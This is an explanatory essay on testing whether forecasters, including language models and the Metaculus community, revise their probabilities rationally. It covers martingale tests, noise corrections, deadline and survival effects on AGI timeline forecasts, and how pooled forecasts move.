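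The baseball site FanGraphs uses a computer program to estimate each team's chance of winning after every play, based on the results of earlier games in similar situations. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities showed the opposite error, moving about 7% less than their loss of uncertainty justified. The link between a score and the final result may have changed even if the rules did not, or the program may have grouped situations too coarsely and so dropped information it had just used.

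Betting odds came closest to the Bayesian standard. On Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against one another, movement in the odds of 286,257 sporting events exceeded uncertainty reduction by 4.6%. Removing very small trades cut the excess to 1.2%. The two measures were nearly equal partly because errors canceled out, as the odds overreacted early in events and underreacted later. An audit of AI forecasts could miss such errors if it reported only one average for the whole life of a question.

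### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues use a regression for language models. The Martingale Score is the slope M from regressing each belief update on the belief that came before it, across many questions:

posterior − prior = c + M × prior + error

Under the martingale property, the prior does not predict the update, so M is zero on average. A positive M indicates entrenchment, where high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, while a negative M means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

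Suppose a model begins four questions at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and ends them at 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The updates are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. The update rises by 0.04 for each 0.2 increase in the prior, so the slope is 0.04 / 0.2, or +0.2. The average excess movement is −0.02, because the model became more certain with very little movement.

He and colleagues considered measuring how much of the variation in updates the prior explains, but that share also depends on how much the updates vary for other reasons. They also tried predicting only the direction of each update, but this ignores its size, and the results looked random. The slope is simple to interpret. If M = 0.2, a prior ten points higher goes with an update two points higher.

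The constant c should be reported along with M, as in Nordhaus's regression. If a model raised every probability by ten points, M would be zero and c would contain the whole bias. A curved pattern can leave both at zero. Updates of +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.05 on the four priors above give a slope of zero and an average change of zero, even though anyone who knew the pattern could predict every update. A score near zero therefore rules out a straight-line tendency but not other violations.

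The score needs only two probabilities per question, which suits language models because they can answer thousands of questions in the time a person takes to revise one forecast. He et al. found mostly positive scores when models reasoned without new evidence.

### Measurement noise

All of these statistics assume that the recorded probability is the forecaster's belief, but often it only approximates that belief. People type a rough number, and researchers who study language models frequently have a second model estimate the belief from the first model's text. If each recorded belief is the true belief plus an independent random error with variance σ², a perfectly rational forecaster will appear to overreact on every measure.

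Noise in the readings makes neighbouring revisions negatively correlated, because they share a reading. If today's reading is too high by chance, the revision up to it is too large and the next one is too low. Noise with variance σ² subtracts σ² from the covariance of neighbouring revisions and adds 2σ² to the variance of each. If the true revisions and the noise both have a variance of 0.01, a rational forecaster's measured revisions will have a correlation of about −0.33.

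The Martingale Score suffers in a similar way, because a prior that is too high by chance tends to come before a fall. For a rational agent the slope becomes

−σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

If true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, this is −0.01 / 0.05, or −0.2. That noise is modest, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for the true beliefs. With the same noise, a model whose true slope was +0.25 would have a measured slope of exactly zero, so the test would miss its entrenchment.

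Noise adds 2σ² to movement at each step, because every change contains two errors. It does not inflate uncertainty reduction, because the errors at the start and end cancel on average. If σ² is 0.01, ten steps add 0.2 to movement, almost as much as the 0.25 expected over the life of a question that starts at 50%. More frequent readings therefore inflate movement more. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, errors that mostly stayed within ten points either way raised movement by 8%, and errors half that size raised it by 2%. Rounding usually had a small effect, in either direction.

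The agreement between two judges roughly indicates how noisy the ratings in a language-model study are. In He and colleagues' data, the ratings of the main judge model and one alternative correlated at 0.78. If both judges were equally noisy and their errors were independent, about 22% of the variance in the ratings would be noise, and a rational model would score about −0.22. The true bias is probably smaller, because some of the disagreement between judges can be consistent, and an error that stays the same from one reading to the next cancels out of the update. Either way, the bias is negative and entrenchment gives positive scores, so this noise can't explain the positive scores in the study and may have made them too low. A negative score is much harder to trust without a correction, because noise alone can produce one.

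### Correcting for noise

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed one for *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, a study of how language models choose laboratory experiments. They mention that the language model Claude Opus 4.8 identified the noise problem in both statistics while searching for bugs, but its proposed fix was not enough.

For the slope they use the previous reading as an instrument, a variable that is related to the true belief but not to the error in the current reading. Call three successive readings b₀, b₁ and b₂. The ordinary score relates the update b₂ − b₁ to b₁, and the error in b₁ appears in both. The corrected score brings in b₀ instead:

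corrected M = Cov(b₂ − b₁, b₀) / Cov(b₁, b₀)

The error in b₀ appears in neither b₁ nor b₂, so it no longer creates a false relationship. For a rational agent the numerator is zero, because b₀ can't predict a later update. The method requires at least three readings of each belief, so it can't correct the results of a study that recorded only a prior and a posterior.

Movement needs a separate correction for noise. An error in one probability affects the changes before and after it with opposite signs, so minus twice the average product of neighbouring changes estimates 2σ², the amount that noise adds to movement at each step. Akke and colleagues subtract this estimate from excess movement, or subtract nothing if it is negative.

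They checked both corrections on a simulated Bayesian agent, with noise added to match their real data. Over 300 runs, the corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to +0.002 and excess movement from +0.024 to −0.001. Both corrected figures were within sampling error of zero, and the corrections also worked when many beliefs were close to 0 or 1. After the same corrections, the real language models still appeared to overreact to experimental results.

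The corrections assume that errors average zero at every true belief and are uncorrelated between readings. The first assumption can't hold exactly near the ends of the scale, since a true belief of 0% can only be misread upward. Errors that persist between readings are a bigger concern. If half of each error carried over to the next reading, with the same variances as before, the ordinary slope for a rational agent would be −0.1, and the corrected slope would still be about −0.06. An agent whose beliefs barely change between readings could fail the corrected test just because its judge's errors were also slow to change.

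The corrections can also remove a real bias. If a forecaster exaggerates the latest news and drops the exaggeration at her next forecast, the record looks just as it would after a reading error, so both corrected statistics would be zero however badly she overreacted. Boero and colleagues accepted the same limitation when they tested only revisions at least two steps apart. The corrected statistics can detect overreaction only if it lasts longer than one step, as it does when a forecaster gives too much weight to each piece of evidence and never removes the excess.

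For language models, it is not clear that the test should correct for all the noise. A model asked the same question twice may give 60% and then 75%. If the difference comes from the judge, it isn't evidence about the model and should be corrected for. If the model itself produces a different probability each time, that variation affects anyone relying on its forecasts, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that large random changes in a person's real beliefs should count as a departure from rationality. Researchers could measure how much of the noise comes from each source by having the judge rate the same text several times and, separately, having the model answer the same question several times.

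## Predictable movement that is not a mistake

In April 2022, the pooled forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of a fairly weak form of AGI shifted to a date about five years sooner, and in May it shifted by about as much again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the forecasters should have seen this coming. He wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" while one's own beliefs take a "random epistemic walk". Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had published no probabilities that anyone could score against the crowd's.

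Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting, disputed the premise. The martingale property requires only that the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero, so a rational forecast can be more likely to move one way than the other, as in the urn example. The imbalance is much greater on some common types of question, where the forecast is likely to fall slightly on any given day and has a small chance of rising sharply.

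### Deadlines

Scott Alexander had raised a similar puzzle in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). In the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Metaculus forecast that Kyiv would fall by April dropped almost every day, from 69% to 14% in two weeks. If a stock did that, Alexander reasoned, traders would bet on further falls until the pattern disappeared, so perhaps the forecasters were too reluctant to update. A reader replied that the probability of a radioactive atom decaying by 1 April also falls every day, unless the atom decays, in which case the probability jumps to 100%.

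Even share prices can move like this. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of the platform's forecasts, describes a company whose shares trade at $100 when a buyer offers $200. The price jumps to about $170 and then rises slowly towards $200 as the deal gets closer, because each quiet day makes the deal less likely to collapse. If it collapses, the price falls back to about $100.

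Another comment there gives a case that is easy to check. Someone rolls a ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, once a day for ten days, and the question is whether a 0 will come up. With n rolls left and no 0 so far, the probability is

p(n) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 65.1% before the first roll. If no 0 appears, it falls to 61.3% after one day, 57.0% after two and 10% after nine, and reaches zero after the tenth. Each forecast is still the average of the two that might follow it:

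p(n) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × p(n−1)

On the first day, the forecast has a 90% chance of falling 3.9 points and a 10% chance of rising 34.9 points, so the expected change is zero. The average forecast over all possible runs never changes.

| Rolls so far | Runs with no 0 yet | Forecast in those runs | Average forecast over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 61.3% | 65.1% |
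| 5 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 10% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 0% | 65.1% |

About 35% of flawless forecasters would therefore lower their forecasts ten times in a row. An audit will record the falls but miss the jumps if it includes only open questions or ends each record at the last forecast before the answer. Every record of AGI forecasts has this problem because AGI hasn't arrived, so no record contains the jump.

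How much of the 55-point drop in the Kyiv forecast could have come from time passing depends on what the forecasters believed at the start. If they thought the city had the same chance of falling each day that it still stood, a forecast of 69% with 32 days left should have dropped to about 48% with 18 days left, well above the actual 14%. If they instead thought there was a 69% chance that Russia's army had a one-in-five chance of taking the city each day, and a 31% chance that it couldn't take the city at all, two weeks without a Russian victory would have made the first possibility very unlikely, and the forecast should have been about 9%. So the drop to 14% could have come from rational forecasters who learned only that Kyiv was still standing, or from forecasters who were slow to revise.

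Forecasts for a later deadline help to separate the two kinds of news. *ukraine 4 prediction market movement modeling* compares the April question with one about whether Russia would control Kyiv on 1 June. In early March the forecasts were about 60% and 72%. Assuming that Russia would not take the city and then leave before June, this implied a 40% chance that Kyiv would survive March and a 12% chance that it would survive March but fall by June. The chance of it falling by June if it survived March was therefore 12/40, or 30%. By mid-March this conditional probability was about 25%. Learning only that Kyiv still stood could not have changed it, because it already assumed that the city would survive all of March. The five-point drop must have come from something else, such as news of how the invasion was going. The post argues that the drop was too small given how badly Russia was doing,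 which would be a sign of slow updating. The steep fall in the April forecast doesn't provide such a sign.

### Forecasts that lean one way

Lewis also claimed more broadly that any forecast other than 50% will tend to move further in the direction it already leans. In early 2022, French president Emmanuel Macron had about a 60% chance of re-election. Lewis argued that if the evidence so far favours Macron, the next piece probably will too. It might raise the forecast to 63%, while a less likely piece of bad news would lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, the good news has to be twice as likely as the bad. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about AI risk. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely should expect to worry less as evidence comes in, so becoming steadily more worried is a warning sign.

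The die is a counterexample to the broader claim. Before the first roll, "yes" is the favourite at 65%, yet there is a 90% chance that the forecast will fall the next day. A favourite is more likely to win in the end, but its probability may fall slightly many times and rise decisively once. Lewis's claim is right for the urn, where each piece of evidence is equally strong whichever side it supports. Carlsmith's red flag depends on the same condition. Someone who gives "no 0" a 35% chance will become steadily more confident of it in 35% of runs, without having made a mistake.

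A large total move can't be very likely, even when skew makes the direction of the next move very predictable. The bound on growing credences in the previous section implies that a rational forecast of 65.1% has at most a 38.7% chance of ever falling to 10%. The die example reaches that limit exactly. So an observer who is 90% sure that a forecast will fall from 65% to 10% must either have better information than the forecaster or have correctly identified a mistake the forecaster made.

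One person who replied to Lewis accepted the mathematics but argued that one-way movement is still some evidence of sluggishness, because sluggish forecasters produce more of it. They guessed that such movement might be twice as likely from a sluggish forecaster as from a rational one. If so, someone who thought a forecaster equally likely to be sluggish or rational should, after seeing such movement, be two-thirds confident that the forecaster is sluggish.

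This is right in principle, but the ratio is often smaller. In the urn, a flawless forecaster's first three revisions have a 37% chance of all going the same way. The chance is no higher for a smoother who moves halfway each time, because one ball of the other colour is still enough to reverse the direction of her revisions. For a smoother who moves only a fifth of the way, the chance rises to 58%, a ratio of about 1.6. With the die, the ratio is exactly one as long as no 0 has come up, since the rational forecast and the sluggish one both fall every day. One-way movement is better evidence of sluggishness when time alone would have moved the forecast in the opposite direction.

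An auditor can also create a drift by measuring revisions on the wrong scale. Forecasters often work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The martingale property holds for probabilities but not for log-odds. When a forecaster gives the red urn a 70% probability, the log-odds are 0.85. After the next ball they will be either 1.69 or zero, with an expected value of 0.98. A perfect forecaster would therefore seem to become more extreme on average, much as an entrenched one does.

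### "When" questions

Questions about dates have the same survival effect, and the use of medians adds a second one. Suppose that AGI has a constant hazard of 10% a year, meaning that however long people have waited, it is always equally likely to arrive in the next moment. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is e^(−0.1t), and the median is the time at which that chance reaches one half:

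t = ln 2 / 0.1 = 6.9 years

If a year passes without AGI, the forecast of the remaining wait is the same as before. The median is still 6.9 years away, so the median date is now a year later. It will move one year later each year until AGI arrives, even though the forecaster's probabilities are correct.

The mean date is ten years away and slips at the same rate as the median, but unlike the median, it has the martingale property. There is a 90.5% chance that AGI doesn't arrive within the year, which moves the mean date one year later, and a 9.5% chance that it does, which moves the date about 9.5 years earlier on average. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel, so the expected change is zero. An arrival moves the median date only about 6.4 years earlier on average, which is too little to balance the slips, so the median date moves about 0.3 years later on average every year.

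How fast the median date slips depends on the forecast. If someone spreads the probability evenly between now and 2060, the median slips by half a year for each year without AGI. If someone thinks the annual hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the median date starts 18 years away and slips by 2.3 years in the first year, because a year without AGI also makes the lower hazard more likely.

The direction, however, is always the same. Let F(t) be the probability that the event happens by date t. Someone who learns only that it has not happened by an earlier date s should change that probability to

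[F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

This is never higher than F(t), so the probability that the event happens by any fixed date falls or stays the same. The median, the mean and every other percentile therefore can't move earlier, which means the passage of time can't explain why AI timelines have shortened. They might have shortened because of real news, because forecasters were correcting an old mistake, or because different people were answering.

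The Metaculus median for AGI was April 2030 in both early 2025 and late 2026, but forecasters probably changed their minds in between. The earlier forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026. If forecasters had learned only that it had not arrived by then, the new median would have split the remaining 75% in half. That would have put it at the old 62.5th percentile, somewhere between 2030 and 2038. Other news had probably made the median some years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

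An auditor can test date forecasts by converting them into probabilities that the event happens by a fixed date. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) takes this approach to forecasts of quantities in general. With the 10% hazard, the chance of AGI within ten years of the first forecast is 63.2%. A year later, it is 100% if AGI has arrived and 59.3% if it hasn't, and the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 63.2%. Using several target years adds less evidence than it seems to, because the probabilities for different years move closely together.

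This removes the problem with medians but not the survival effect, since the probability of AGI by 2040 should still drift down as long as AGI doesn't arrive. The comparison of deadlines for Kyiv suggests that an auditor could instead track the probability of AGI by 2040 given that it has not arrived by 2030. Until 2030, the passage of time alone can't change this conditional probability. Its expected change is zero only across the cases in which AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, so the test won't be exact until then. Forecasters would also need to publish enough of their distributions for an auditor to calculate it, and many give only a median.

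When people give a single date, it may not be their median. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, examined nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked people what they expected to earn. They could reject the hypothesis that the answers were rational forecasts of the mean or the median, but not that they were rational forecasts of the mode, the single most likely value. If AGI has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arriving at any moment given that it hasn't arrived yet, its most likely arrival time is always now. Someone who reports the most likely time could therefore answer "very soon" every year for decades without being inconsistent.

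Even a true median has to meet only a loose standard. Dimitriadis and colleagues' test for medians checks whether outcomes fall above the forecasts as often as below them, whatever the forecaster knew at the time. It ignores how far the outcomes are from the forecasts. The test also requires outcomes on many questions, and there will be only one for AGI.

### Looking back from the outcome

A forecast that was unpredictable when someone made it can look predictable once the answer is known. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, imagine two people. Alice is a Bayesian who doesn't know whether a claim is true, and Carroll knows that it is. Alice expects her probability to stay where it is on average. Carroll expects it to rise, whatever kind of evidence she is about to see, unless the evidence is useless. If Alice's present probability is p and her next one is Q, Carroll's expectation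 is

E[Q | true] = p + Var(Q) / p

The more informative the evidence, the more Q varies and the larger the rise that Carroll expects.

Suppose many flawless observers start from 50%, and we look only at those who turn out to be watching the red urn. Their average probability for the red urn is 58% after one ball, 64% after two and 69% after three. On a chart, they would seem to be moving slowly towards an obvious answer. The average for observers watching the blue urn falls by the same amounts, so the average over both groups stays at 50%. An audit that selects events because they happened, or technologies because they succeeded, will find slow updating even where there is none.

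Hart and Rinott add that the result can reverse if Carroll knows more than whether the claim is true. Suppose Carroll knows that the die will show its only 0 on the tenth roll. The claim is true, but Alice's forecast will move away from the truth for nine days, from 65% to 10%, and then jump to 100%. People looking back usually know both whether an event happened and how, so rational forecasts can seem to them to have moved in the wrong direction as well as too slowly.

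People with extreme views also look better in hindsight than they should. Lewis describes ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% and one forecaster gives 99%. In the nine that happen, the crowd moves towards the forecaster, who appears to have been ahead of it every time. Yet the forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because of the one event that didn't happen.

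Yudkowsky partly answers the charge of hindsight. In April, Yudkowsky suggested that Metaculus should forecast what its own forecast would be in three years, and later counted the further move in May as a successful prediction. But this prediction was easy to get right, because the Metaculus median for general AI swings widely. It went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September. With swings that large, the median is likely to move five years earlier at some point in three years, whether or not the forecasters are slow.

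### One long run

Even a long record can mislead if it is a single history. In *Learning About the Long Run* (2021), Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson study forecasts of American interest rates and economic growth. The errors in these forecasts were predictable for about 40 years. The researchers ask whether Bayesian forecasters who did not know the true model of the economy would have made similarly predictable errors.

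The simulated forecasters treat the interest rate as the sum of a slow-moving part and short-lived fluctuations. The fluctuations account for most of the change from one quarter to the next, so each new figure contains very little information about the slow-moving part. In 1951 the forecasters consider large, lasting changes in interest rates unlikely, which is reasonable after a long period on the gold or silver standard. Rates then rise for decades before falling for decades. Although the forecasters apply Bayes' rule throughout, they still reproduce the main errors in the real forecasts, including the apparent underreaction.

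In a further simulation, Farmer and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew the forecasters had the right kind of model. Forecasters who initially expected too little persistence in rates seemed to underreact, and those who expected too much seemed to overreact. Neither pattern appeared when initial beliefs were centred on the truth. Forecasters whose initial beliefs were wrong were still far from the truth after 70 years of learning.

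This is like the urn forecaster who starts with the wrong probability, except that the evidence is so weak that the error lasts a lifetime. Forty years of forecasts are close to a single observation for this purpose, because they all depend on one set of initial beliefs about one economy. So is a decade of AI timelines. If AI progress has a long-run speed that people can learn only slowly, and it is faster than they reasonably expected, their forecasts will keep moving earlier for years.

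The defence is weaker for quantities that people can learn about quickly. Farmer and colleagues say that predictable errors should not last long if a variable is stable and not very persistent, or repeats a regular pattern. New AI benchmark results come out every few weeks, so a forecaster who has been wrong in the same direction on dozens of separate benchmarks has had many chances to notice. Even a reasonable starting belief may be worse than one someone else held at the time. If Yudkowsky meant that better beliefs were available, only comparing scored forecasts could establish that.

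The dispute over the Metaculus forecasters of 2022 is about what they could have known before May. The second move followed the release of Gato, a DeepMind system that could both play games and handle language. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in a comment on Jotto999's post that the forecasters should have updated earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. David Johnston, who was forecasting on the question, replied that the main doubt had been when anyone would bother to build one system with the particular mix of abilities the question required, rather than the components. Johnston's own forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and Gato led him to move his to 2026.

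## How pooled forecasts on platforms move

When DeepMind released Gato, Johnston changed his forecast in one step to a date eight years earlier. The Metaculus median combines many people's forecasts, and it can move gradually towards a new value over days or weeks even if each person switches to that value in one step. It can also move when nobody has changed their mind. A smooth pooled forecast is therefore poor evidence that the people behind it are slow to revise their own forecasts.

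### Old forecasts stay in the pool

Alexander offered a possible technical explanation for the falling Kyiv forecast. Perhaps many people forecast 80% when the war began, and events soon showed that the real probability was closer to 10%. If a few more people then forecast 10% each day, the average of old and new forecasts would fall gradually.

Suppose 40 people forecast 80%, and news then makes 10% the right forecast. None of the 40 comes back to the site, but four new people join each day and forecast 10%. After t days the simple average, in percent, is

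(40 × 80 + 4t × 10) / (40 + 4t) = 10 + 700 / (10 + t)

The average falls to 74% on the first day, 68% on the second and 64% on the third, and is still 45% after ten days. Anyone who knew how the pool worked could have predicted all ten falls, even though no individual ever revised a forecast.

Much the same happens if the original members do return, but at different times. Suppose that each day a random fraction r of the members replace their old forecasts with the efficient one, F*(t), and the rest do nothing. The average forecast P is then

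P(t) = (1 − r)P(t−1) + rF*(t)

This is the earlier formula for a forecaster who smooths, with λ equal to 1 − r. Nordhaus's regression therefore gives the same slope for a crowd of flawless forecasters who rarely log in as for one person who dislikes large changes.

Most people log in rarely. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a US intelligence agency's four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and the average volunteer made a first forecast on each and revised it once. If volunteers revised once every 81 days at random, a simple average of their forecasts would take about eight weeks to absorb half of any news. The real delay is probably shorter, because people are more likely to log in when something has happened.

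Forecasters on a platform don't all update on the same day. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* includes its writer's account of being slow on unfamiliar topics, often updating only when a question becomes popular enough to reach the front page, and then usually toward the crowd's forecast. The best-informed forecasters may respond to news within hours and everyone else over the following weeks, so the pooled forecast keeps moving in the direction it first moved.

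### How Metaculus weights forecasts

Metaculus reduces the delay by giving newer forecasts more weight. According to its *FAQ*, the site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on each side. When N people have already answered, roughly √N new forecasts can change the prediction substantially. In a pool of 100 forecasts, for example, the newest 13 have slightly more than half of the weight.

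Here is the earlier example again, with the same 40 people at 80% and four newcomers a day at 10%:

| Days since the news | Simple average | Average with Metaculus's weights | Median with Metaculus's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 59% | 80% |
| 2 | 68% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 64% | 35% | 10% |
| 5 | 57% | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 13% | 10% |

The weighted median falls in a single step because the example has only two opinions. If the original forecasts were spread evenly between 70% and 90%, the median would fall to about 76% on the first day and to 10% on the second. Either way, the pool catches up after eight new forecasts, which might take an hour on a busy question or months on an obscure one.

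By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. That is nine days for a question open for 90 days and three years for one open for 30 years, so old forecasts can last longest on long-range questions, which include many of the questions about AI.

The pooled forecast can move when people join or withdraw. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% throughout a five-day question. Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, while Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The community prediction on the five days is 70%, 60%, 60%, 50% and 50%. It falls 10 points when Cedar joins and another 10 after Bailey withdraws, though none of the three revises a forecast. Reaffirming a forecast can have a similar effect, because re-entering an old number makes it one of the newest forecasts and so increases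 its weight. If only the optimists reaffirm, the median can rise although nobody has become more optimistic.

These changes in membership could matter a lot for the AGI question, which about 1,900 people have answered. If all their forecasts were still active, the newest 59 would have half the weight. On date questions, each person submits a whole probability distribution, and Metaculus combines these using the same kind of weights. Suppose an impressive new model attracts 59 enthusiasts who all expect AGI soon. Their forecasts would make up half of the combined distribution, which would shift back as the regular forecasters returned. The median would jump and then reverse, much like the forecast of one person who had overreacted.

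### Averages over time

Averaging readings over time can make a chart of forecasts look smooth even if the forecasts respond to news at once. Suppose a researcher records a forecast twice a month and publishes the average of the two readings. News that arrives between the two March readings affects only the second, so half of its effect appears in the March average and the other half in April's. The published series then moves twice in the same direction in response to one piece of news.

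Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, calculated the size of this effect for a series whose changes are unpredictable. If each published figure is the average of m evenly spaced readings, neighbouring changes in the published figures have a correlation of

(m² − 1) / [2(2m² + 1)]

This correlation is 1/6 for two readings per period, 0.24 for weekly averages of daily readings, and very close to 0.25 for monthly averages. By the earlier sample-size calculation, about 125 pairs would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. With two and a half years of weekly averages, the auditor could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that an efficient forecaster was smoothing.

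Moving averages are worse, because each one shares most of its readings with the next. In *The Effect of Averaging Variables Which Are the Cumulative Sum*, Watkins finds correlations between successive changes of 1/2 for a two-period window and 2/3 for a three-period window. For a seven-day moving average read daily, the correlation is 6/7. Watkins also shows that averaging creates a positive correlation between the level of a series and its next change, which would look like entrenchment in a Martingale Score.

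Watkins recommends using the value at a fixed point in each period, such as its last day, instead of the average. This removes the effect of averaging over time, but not the delays that come from averaging over people.

### Members can overreact while the pool underreacts

Individual economic forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts, as the error regression showed earlier. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the 2018 paper, gives that regression's slopes for 22 series. For the average forecast, the slope was positive in 17 series, meaning underreaction, and nine of those slopes were statistically significant. For individual forecasters, it was negative in 14 series, meaning overreaction, and eight of those were significant.

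| Forecast | Slope for the average forecast | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Housing starts | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Unemployment is an exception, as are short-term interest rates, because individuals underreacted too.

The same forecasters can produce both slopes if each sees different information. Suppose a development in AI would justify moving the mean date for AGI eight years earlier if everyone understood it perfectly. But each forecaster has only a private estimate of this shift, equal to the true value plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the true shifts do. A rational forecaster moves by half of her estimate, since half of the variation in the estimates is error. In a large group the errors cancel, so the average forecast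 moves four years. That is half as far as the group's combined information justifies, although every member has responded correctly.

Now suppose each forecaster overreacts, moving by three-quarters of her impression when she should move by half. She overshoots by a quarter of her impression, so her slope is −0.25 / 0.75, or −0.33. The average forecast moves six years, which is still two too few, so its slope is 2/6, or +0.33. An auditor who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the forecasters underreacted.

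This explanation works only if people respond to different news, and economic forecasters apparently do. In 77% of quarters, fewer than 80% of those forecasting nominal GDP revised in the same direction. But much of the news about AI is public, such as the release of a new model, and in early 2026 the people who revised their AGI timelines all moved them in the same direction. If the Metaculus median lags behind a well-publicised release, the cause is more likely to be old forecasts or forecasters' real slowness to update than private information. Still, two people can read the same announcement and disagree about what it means, which has much the same effect as private information.

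Researchers also dispute whether the individuals overreact at all. In *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, Sung (2021) attributes both slopes to two kinds of random error, one that people make when taking in new information and another when remembering old information. Bordalo and colleagues anticipated a simpler version of this objection, that noise in the recorded forecasts had produced the negative slopes. They related errors in forecasts for one quarter to revisions of forecasts for another, so that the same misrecorded number could not appear on both sides, and the slopes remained negative. This check works if the errors in different numbers are independent, but it works less well against Sung's kind of noise, because someone who misjudges the state of the economy will probably get all her forecasts wrong.

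Combining individual records in one regression creates a further problem, which could affect any study of AI timelines. Some people are always more optimistic than others. An optimist about growth tends to receive disappointing news, lower her forecast, and still end up too high. Her downward revisions are therefore followed by outcomes below her forecasts, which looks like underreaction even if she responds correctly to each piece of news. When Bordalo and colleagues removed these differences by giving each forecaster a separate constant in the regression, the number of series with a negative slope rose from 14 to 16.

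If a pool moves too little because its members each hold only part of the information, the platform can correct it by pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%. Metaculus did this with a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which also gave more weight to people with good records. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the adjusted forecast had a better Brier score than the community prediction, 0.182 against 0.207. On 88 resolved AI questions about quantities and dates, it did slightly worse, scoring 0.103 against 0.096 on a comparable measure. Excess caution in the pool could explain the first result, but so could the extra weight given to good forecasters. Metaculus stopped producing the adjusted forecast in November 2024.

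### Do Metaculus forecasts have momentum?

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* reports the most direct test of a platform's revisions. The writer checked whether a change in the community median on one day predicted the next day's change, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on all kinds of topics. A change on one day tended to be followed by a change in the opposite direction the next.

The reversals were strongest on questions with few forecasts, which suggests noise. When only a handful of people have answered, one careless forecast can move the median, and the median moves back when someone else responds. On the busiest questions the correlation was slightly positive, and the writer estimated it by eye at about 0.1. After adjusting for the number of forecasters, the writer still found slight momentum over one day, but over two days the forecasts tended to reverse slightly.

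A correlation of 0.1 means that after a ten-point rise, the forecast will rise by about one more point the next day. In the smoothing formula, the pool would absorb 90% of the news on the first day. Alexander's explanation implies much more momentum. In the example with 40 old forecasts and a simple average, each day's fall is more than 80% as large as the one before. Noise could be hiding some momentum on the busy questions too, but probably not that much. If the estimate is about right, old forecasts don't slow the pooled forecast on Metaculus's popular questions for long.

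The estimate is rough, though. It has no standard error, and the writer had "to torture the data" to find any momentum, wasn't convinced that it was real, and had little confidence that the result applied to any particular question. The test is also of little use for detecting slow drifts, and the complaint about AI timelines is about drifts over years. An average rise of a tenth of a point a day is hard to see among daily changes of several points, but it adds up to 36 points in a year.

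Momentum should be easier to remove in a prediction market than in a pool. A trader who sees that a price is out of date can profit by buying until it is right. On Metaculus she has only one vote, so she will outscore the crowd if she is right, but the pool will hardly move until others agree with her. Still, the Betfair market odds that Augenblick and Rabin studied overreacted early in events and underreacted late. Markets are also not always more accurate than pools. Atanasov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pools beat prediction markets once the researchers gave more weight to people with good records.

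### People who make small, frequent revisions

A platform could also give more weight to people whose revisions show skill. This would be especially useful for AGI, because nobody has a record of correct AGI dates. Atanasov and colleagues used the Good Judgment data to test whether people's revisions on half the questions predicted their accuracy on the other half. The 481 questions came from four seasons between 2011 and 2015, and the volunteers worked alone, without seeing one another's forecasts.

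The most accurate people revised often and in small steps. Atanasov and colleagues split the volunteers at the median number of forecasts per question (1.6) and the median revision size (19 percentage points). They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which a 50% forecast for a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Revisions | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
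| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

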